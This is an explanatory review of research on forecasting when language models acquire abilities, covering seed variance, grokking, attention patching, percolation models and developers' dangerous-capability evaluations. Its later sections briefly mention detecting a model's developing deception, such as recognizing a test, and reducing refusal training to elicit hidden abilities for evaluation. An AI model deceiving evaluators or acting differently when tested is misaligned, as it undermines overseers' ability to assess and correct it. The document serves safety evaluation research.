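Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much for the MMLU experiment, so the researchers took the public Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy was in the upper cluster. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

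When runs fall into two clusters, gradual progress can look like a jump. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump at the first size where the run happened to land in the upper cluster. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from the same task by choosing seeds. In the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better.

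However, successful runs appeared abruptly as model size increased. No run succeeded below a minimum size (three layers in one version of the addition task). At that size, some runs formed a successful cluster, but most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

The clusters remain when a continuous measure replaces all-or-nothing scoring. For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the scores still formed two clusters. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had only one peak across the same 80 seeds, so it did not reveal how much the models differed on MMLU.

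These scores were measured at the end of training, but differences in when runs acquire the ability could produce them. Suppose an ability has the same chance of appearing at each step, every run stops at step 100,000, and doubling a model's size halves the average time until the ability appears.

| Relative model size | Average wait | Runs with the ability at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 22% |
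| 2 | 200,000 | 39% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 8 | 50,000 | 86% |
| 16 | 25,000 | 98% |

Most runs fail at the second size and succeed at the third, although nothing special happens between the two. In this example, every failed run stopped too soon.

That explanation doesn't fit every task. In the question task, the correct rule moves the main verb to the front, as in "Does my unicorn move?", but a shortcut that moves the first verb also fits all the training questions. On sentences where the two rules differ, most of the six-layer models scored close to 100% and some scored close to 0%. The low scorers had consistently learned the shortcut, so they may never switch. A forecast for such a task needs a probability that the ability never appears, as well as a distribution for when it does.

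### Fifty runs of the same language models

The best evidence on timing in language models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a public set of 50 training runs. It combines 45 new Pythia runs with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps.

Average benchmark scores were similar across runs. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 at every model size, and only two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, ended up as clear outliers. But agreement between seeds on individual questions settled at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

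Baherwani and colleagues, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at single abilities in the same suite and found them far less regular. In one test, the model reads a string of characters, then the same string without its last character, and must supply the missing character. They dated the ability to the first checkpoint at which the right character was the model's top choice. Models of the same size trained with different seeds reached this point at widely different steps. All ten seeds learned the task at 160 and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

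Three further tests gave the same general pattern. In one, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the passage, and even small models learned this early. In another, it had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something, and models with around 124 million weights never learned this in most seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply, so the suddenness doesn't come from counting an answer as correct only when it is the model's top choice.

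Part of the scatter comes from the tests, because each used a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that even within one model, the onset differed between prompts for the same task. A score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually and probably vary less between seeds, but it would also hide the sudden changes.

### Copying attention from the next checkpoint

To find out what a model lacked just before it acquired an ability, Baherwani and colleagues used a method called patching:

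1. Take the first checkpoint that gives the right answer and the checkpoint before it.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record each head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gives to each token.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but make one head use its recorded pattern. Repeat this for every head.
4. Choose the 16 heads that raised the probability of the right answer most, and patch them all together.

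With these patterns, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. No single head was enough. In the string task, for example, the model needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. The rest of the earlier model could evidently use the right information once attention supplied it, so the model had yet to learn where to attend.

This shows what was missing just before the capability appeared, but not what caused the whole delay. The two checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, and other parts of the network may have become ready only shortly before. In a copying task, the right attention pattern also nearly determines the answer. Patching much earlier checkpoints would show how long the rest of the network had been ready.

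An experiment on small transformers gives stronger evidence. The models were trained on an artificial task in which each symbol depended on three adjacent symbols earlier in the sequence. With long sequences, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right positions from the first step, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the sequence length. This suggests that learning which positions to attend to accounted for nearly all of the delay in this task.

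Patching can't forecast an onset because it needs a checkpoint from after the onset. A forecaster could instead set the correct attention pattern by hand, but success would show only that attention was the missing part, not when the network would learn it.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads finds one sooner. If each search had a constant chance of success per step, doubling the number of heads would halve the average wait for a single pattern but leave the relative spread unchanged. Large models would then acquire the ability earlier without becoming easier to predict in percentage terms, but nobody has tested this.

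### Why some transitions vary more than others

The timing of grokking in small networks varies less between seeds than the timing of these abilities. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention on modular arithmetic and repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights to add digits modulo 10 and found a wider spread in grokking times.

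| Transition | Seeds | Variation in onset |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Aoyama and colleagues) | 3 in each of 6 settings | standard deviation 2–16% |
| Grokking (Kataria) | 5 in each of 10 settings | standard deviation typically 8%, at most 18% |
| Grokking (Truong and colleagues) | several per setting | about 20% |
| Grokking (Ootani) | 10 | epoch 320 to epoch 760 |
| Hard arithmetic tasks (Billa) | 3 at each of 6 sizes | typically 300 to 3,600 steps |
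| Repeating a string (Baherwani and colleagues) | 10 at each of 5 sizes | widely different steps, and sometimes never |

The studies define onset differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The definition also affects the spread. In one of Truong and colleagues' two-layer transformers, the onset varied far more between seeds at a threshold of 99% accuracy than at 95%. The induction-head figures are rough because the gap between checkpoints near the onset was more than twice the standard deviation in every setting.

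Even so, the gap between induction heads and string repetition is too large to come from definitions alone. One likely reason is the amount of training signal. Simple copying improves predictions in almost every passage of ordinary text, and any of several heads can learn it. A more specific pattern is useful less often and requires several heads to learn matching parts, so when the model learns it depends more on chance.

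Timing also varies more when a network is only just able to learn the task. Kataria's largest spread, 18%, came from a setting with weak weight decay and a low learning rate, where some networks might not grok at all before training stops. In the Pythia runs, only the smallest models failed on some seeds. An ability that is unpredictable in a small model may therefore be predictable in a larger one, but the larger model will have other abilities that it can only just learn.

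Near such a boundary, the same seed can produce different outcomes. Ootani trained networks from 300 seeds twice, changing only the number of processor threads, which affects the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the last digits. For 49 seeds, the network generalized in one run but not the other. These changes went in both directions, so the total number of successes differed little, with 74 using one thread and 81 using four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU reversed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds.

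The outcomes of two independent sets of runs with these success rates would differ for about 38% of seeds in the first comparison and 25% in the second. The rounding changes altered the outcome for 16% and 19% of seeds, so they had between two fifths and three quarters of the effect of drawing a new seed. Ootani doesn't claim that large models are equally sensitive. But for a network like this one, a forecaster who knew the settings, the data order and every initial weight still couldn't be sure whether it would grok. Other differences between seeds are predictable once training is under way, as Howe showed with an internal signal.

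### How many runs does a forecast need?

A few earlier runs are enough to estimate a typical onset. If onsets have a standard deviation of 20%, a forecast based on one earlier run has a typical error of about 28%. Averaging ten runs reduces the error to 21%, and averaging more cannot bring it below 20%.

Estimating the range takes more runs. If n earlier runs used the same settings, the chance that the next run's onset falls between their earliest and latest onsets is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The last column of the table assumes that onsets follow a bell curve.

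| Earlier runs | Chance that the next run falls within their range | True standard deviation ÷ measured value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 94% | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The three seeds used in several of the studies above can therefore show that timing varies, but not by how much. About 20 runs would give a 90% range.

Predicting whether an ability will appear at all can take still more runs. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) points out that ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 69% to 100%. By the same calculation, if none of ten runs acquires a dangerous ability, the chance that the next one does could be as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs without the ability.

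Small samples have produced misleading results. In Ootani's early runs, changing the number of threads appeared to cut the grokking rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics processor appeared to cut it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions.

A forecaster can also combine runs with different settings. Kataria trained networks with 384 combinations of settings, one seed each, and fitted a survival model, which gives the probability that a network has still not grokked at each step. Medical researchers use the same kind of model for the time until a patient relapses. Of the 356 runs that finished, 59 had not grokked by step 150,000. The model treats their onset as falling somewhere after that step, so Kataria didn't have to decide whether they would ever generalize.

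The fitted curve has a shape parameter of 1.4, so the chance of grokking per step rises slowly during training (a value of 1 would mean a constant chance). For any one combination of settings, the curve puts 80% of onsets between 0.26 and 2.4 times the median, a ninefold range. But runs that differed only in their seed usually varied by only about 8%. Most of the range must therefore come from errors in the formula that predicts timing from settings, and a single trial run at the settings in question would remove much of that error.

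The developer of a very large model trains it only once, so the spread between seeds has to be estimated from smaller models. In the PolyPythias runs, this would have made a forecaster far too confident. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into five phases using statistics of its weights, such as their average size. In the four smaller model sizes, the step at which a phase began had a standard deviation across seeds of at most 3,500 steps. In the largest size, the standard deviation was more than 20,000 steps for three of the four phase boundaries, even with the two outlier runs excluded.

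The researchers also could not reliably predict a run's final performance from its early training. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, even though the two outliers left the usual sequence of phases long before their scores dropped.

A single large run also isn't enough to judge a probabilistic forecast. If the forecast gave a 10% chance of onset before step 50,000 and the ability appeared at step 40,000, the forecast may have been wrong or the run may have been unusual. A partial solution is to forecast many abilities in the same run and check whether about 80% of the onsets fall inside the 80% ranges. But one disturbance in training can delay many abilities together, so the onsets are not independent, and 100 abilities in one run are much weaker evidence than one ability in 100 runs.

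## Can a transition be forecast in a capability that no one has specified?

Researchers can forecast such a transition only to a limited extent. Some measurements show that a network is changing without showing what it is learning. Researchers can also find unnamed skills in a finished model and watch for them in the next training run. But they can't use either approach to predict when a network will acquire an ability that no earlier model has had.

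Forecasting a transition in an unspecified capability is difficult because most forecasting methods start from a test of the capability. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the five frequencies of the finished solution, and Golwala's ILDR requires the correct answers. Researchers could define the prefix-matching score only because they already knew what an induction head does. Fine-tuning small models to predict an ability requires examples of the task.

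### The probe-set problem

Hennick and Corlouer's method comes closer to detecting an unspecified ability. It looks for losses that start to vary together, and the researcher doesn't have to say which ability might be causing this. But it uses only the examples in the probe set, so it can't detect a change that affects none of them. Hennick and Corlouer point out that every interpretable method of detecting transitions has this problem. They compare it to quantum chemistry, where chemists describe a molecule with a limited set of mathematical functions and can miss the breaking of a chemical bond if they choose the wrong set.

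The problem hardly arose in their experiments, because even a small random sample contained relevant examples. In clock arithmetic, for instance, every example depends on the same ability.

In ordinary text, by contrast, an ability might affect only one passage in 10,000. A random probe set of 1,000 passages would then have about a 10% chance of including an affected passage. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 passages, which would contain three affected ones on average.

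A probe set that large can also hide a new ability in noise. Suppose each loss has a variance of 1 and the sliding window holds 100 measurements. If 30,000 losses vary independently, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix will be about 335 by chance alone. Three losses that move perfectly together because of the new ability produce an eigenvalue of only 3, so the ability would be undetectable. In a hand-picked set of 100 examples, 20 of which need the ability, the corresponding eigenvalue would be about 20, while the largest produced by chance would be about 4.

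Choosing the examples by hand therefore works much better, but it requires guessing what the model will learn. A researcher worried about deceptive behaviour could include passages about blackmail and about recognizing a test, but still couldn't know whether those passages cover the kind of deception the model will develop.

### Measurements that don't require a named ability

Average loss on ordinary text can be measured without specifying a capability. It reflects every skill that helps predict text, but it barely changes when a model learns a rare one. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 bits to zero, the average falls by 0.00005 bits. The local learning coefficient and Xu's commutator defect don't require specifying a capability either, but the coefficient doesn't show what a model is learning, and the defect also rose in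 networks that never generalized.

The loss may be more useful for predicting how many skills a model will learn. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to

n^(−α),

where n is the number of skills learned. For the six smaller Pythia models they measured, α was about 0.083 (a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend). With that value, a 1% fall in the removable loss requires about 13% more skills. A model that already had 10,000 skills would gain about 1,300 while its loss curve hardly moved.

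This calculation assumes that each token depends on at most one skill and that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies. Language models don't fit the first assumption well. Even if the count were right, it would not show whether any of the 1,300 skills was dangerous.

### Finding skills that nobody listed

Michaud and colleagues also developed a way to find skills without naming them first. It uses the gradient of the loss on a single example, which determines how training on that example would change each weight. If the gradients for two examples point in the same direction, learning from one also helps with the other, so the examples may depend on the same skill. In a network with two weights, for example, the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles.

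A clustering algorithm groups examples with similar gradients, and a person can then read each group to see what its members have in common. When Michaud and colleagues did this for a language model's next-token predictions, they found groups that each matched a coherent behaviour. They also tentatively found that the frequencies of these behaviours roughly follow the power law their theory predicts.

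These groups describe what a trained model already does. Examples that a network still gets wrong also have gradients, so a researcher could try to group those examples before the network has learned the skill. But the useful part of the gradient is tiny on many plateaus. In the two-weight network, with a target of 1 and both weights at 0.001, each slope is about 350 times smaller than it is halfway to the target. Unrelated differences between examples could easily hide such a weak signal. Grouping would be even harder for sparse parity, which gives no partial signal.

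A researcher could instead group tokens by the shape of their loss curves. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on a single skill, so that its loss drops at one model size. Monogenic tokens whose losses drop at the same model size might share a skill.

But unrelated skills can also appear at the same time. If a model learns 10,000 skills evenly over 100,000 steps, and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, about 100 skills will appear between each pair of checkpoints. Combining the loss curves with gradients could help separate these skills. Even then, a loss curve shows a skill only after the loss has dropped, which is too late for a forecast in that run.

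### Structures that many tasks share

A forecaster may not need to list every task if many of them depend on the same thing. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, build this into their definition of an emergent capability, which has three conditions:

- Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the capability.
- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
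- The improvement tracks the learning of some structure in the data that makes those tasks easier.

They argue that researchers should measure how well a network has learned the structure itself. Physicists call the equivalent measure an order parameter, a quantity that shows when a system changes phase. For example, a measure of how regularly particles are arranged shows when a liquid becomes a crystal.

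A smooth score is not enough if it ignores the structure of the task. Suppose a model is asked to add 10 and 11, which make 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a score based on digit errors is the same for both, even though 22 is much closer to 21.

Lubana and colleagues tested their approach on transformers that learned an artificial language with two known structures. A grammar produces sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective, subject, adverb, verb", and type constraints determine which words can go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The models rarely saw the same sentence twice, so explanations of grokking that begin with a memorized training set don't apply.

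The researchers trained the models to do simple reasoning tasks with sentences from this language. Once a model had learned the grammar and type constraints, its performance on the narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

To predict when this would happen, they compared learning to percolation, the process in which separate clusters join into a large connected one as links are added. In their comparison, a diagram has entities such as "man" and "woman" on one side and properties such as "tall" and "walks" on the other, and a line joins an entity to a property if a training sentence pairs them. If "man" and "woman" have both appeared with "tall", and "man" has appeared with "walks", a model could infer that "woman" can go with "walks" too. Such inferences are possible only where a chain of lines connects the words.

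The standard theory of random graphs gives the point at which a large cluster forms. Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and each possible pair has appeared with probability p. An entity is then linked to about pK properties, and each of those is linked to about pE entities. Following the lines from one entity therefore leads to about p²EK others. Clusters stay small while this number is below 1 and can grow very large once it is above 1. The threshold is

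p = 1/√(EK),

which corresponds to √(EK) different pairs.

With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, there are 4 million possible pairs, and the threshold is only 2,000 of them. With 16,000 properties, the threshold is 4,000 pairs. If training supplies new pairs at a steady rate, reaching the threshold in a language with four times as many properties should take twice as many steps.

Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the emergence point shifted in their experiments when they changed the structure of the data. The model predicts a relative shift, so a forecaster would still have to measure the emergence point for one version of the data.

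Applying the same calculation to web text would be much harder, because nobody has a complete diagram of which words can go together. Real pairings are also far from random, so a property that applies to thousands of things, such as "new", would join clusters much sooner than the simple formula predicts. Lubana and colleagues claim only that such a theory can be built "at times", when researchers can describe the structure the model is learning.

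When researchers know the structure behind a capability, they can make a forecast that covers tasks nobody has listed. Induction heads are the best example from language models. The formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts roughly when the heads will form, and therefore when the model should start to improve at many tasks that depend on copying from earlier text. It doesn't predict which of those tasks the model will do well, since many will need other skills too.

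### From finding a skill to forecasting it

Researchers can identify a skill in one training run and then try to forecast when it will appear in the next. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking at which tasks improve together, working out what they share and designing a test for it. Researchers could then use this test to infer when a separate run will improve on those tasks. They could also use gradient clustering to find groups of examples that an existing model handles well, check which groups a new model still gets wrong, and predict from the frequencies of those groups when the new model will learn them.

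By the second run, the skill has been specified, although nobody had to think of it in advance. The method would suit a developer training a small model after a large one. It would be least useful for the most capable model yet trained, because no other model the developer could examine has its new abilities.

Michaud and colleagues analysed the behaviour of trained models, and Lubana and colleagues designed their own language and tasks, so neither group forecast a skill that was still unidentified when a run began. Yang's early ranking of which features would become meaningful is a partial exception, because the features had no names when they formed. But Yang scored them by part of speech, so the ranking could find only features related to grammar.

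A fair test would hold out abilities as well as training runs. One team would choose 50 abilities and keep the list secret. A second team would monitor a training run with general measurements, recording each alarm and the predicted date of the transition. The teams would then compare the alarms with when each of the 50 abilities appeared. This would give a reliable count of missed transitions, but false alarms would be harder to count, because an alarm that matched none of the 50 might be a mistake or a response to an ability neither team had considered.

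Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, applies similar reasoning to safety assessments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that the risk from each is limited. Mowshowitz replies that this argument provides little evidence about threats missing from the list, unless the eight serve as a held-out test set, meaning that nobody prepared for them specifically.

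### What developers do without a forecast

One practical response is to define a dangerous ability by its consequences, whichever combination of skills produces them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

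The policy's threshold for automated research is more general still. One way to meet it is for overall AI progress to reach twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. This measure could capture the combined effect of many unnamed skills, but even experts with access to the data can disagree about whether the rate has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

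Developers also run large collections of tests, which can reveal abilities that nobody expected. These tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring near the maximum on most tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an internal model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability.

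Averaging many tests can also hide a large change in one of them. Mowshowitz notes that a general capability index put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, equivalent to about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Some new abilities are large enough to be obvious once a model is finished. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically.

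After discovering an ability that no one had specified, a developer can write a test for it and run the test on earlier checkpoints. The results show when the ability appeared and, if checkpoints were saved frequently, help show how suddenly. They also provide evidence for forecasting the next run, but this method gives no warning in the run where the ability first appears.

Developers can also train a model further to bring out abilities that it has but doesn't normally show. One approach, which applies across tasks, is to reduce the training that makes a model refuse requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of such a version on planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. Refusals are then less likely to hide an ability, but someone still has to choose which tasks to test.

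### A test that might miss a step change

Anthropic's biology tests in November 2026 show how hard it is to get advance warning from this kind of evidence. Teams of experts worked on open-ended problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, using the model however they liked. This kind of test can reveal useful combinations of skills that a fixed list of questions would miss. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the company's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

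Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The company had given similar reasons in September for Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted the method. He argued that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses and a model will turn out to have made a step change. He was not convinced that these tests would detect this in advance. He also asked what score would have crossed the threshold.

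The doubt is reasonable because the tests measure what a model can do now. Designing something new requires several abilities at once, so one persistent weakness can keep the result poor while the other abilities improve. Removing that weakness could then raise performance abruptly, as happens when the last missing part of an induction head forms. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days shows that the model's help is becoming more valuable, but not when its judgement will improve.

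The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also takes precautions that don't depend on predicting a transition. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but the generally available Fable has strong biology safeguards. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.
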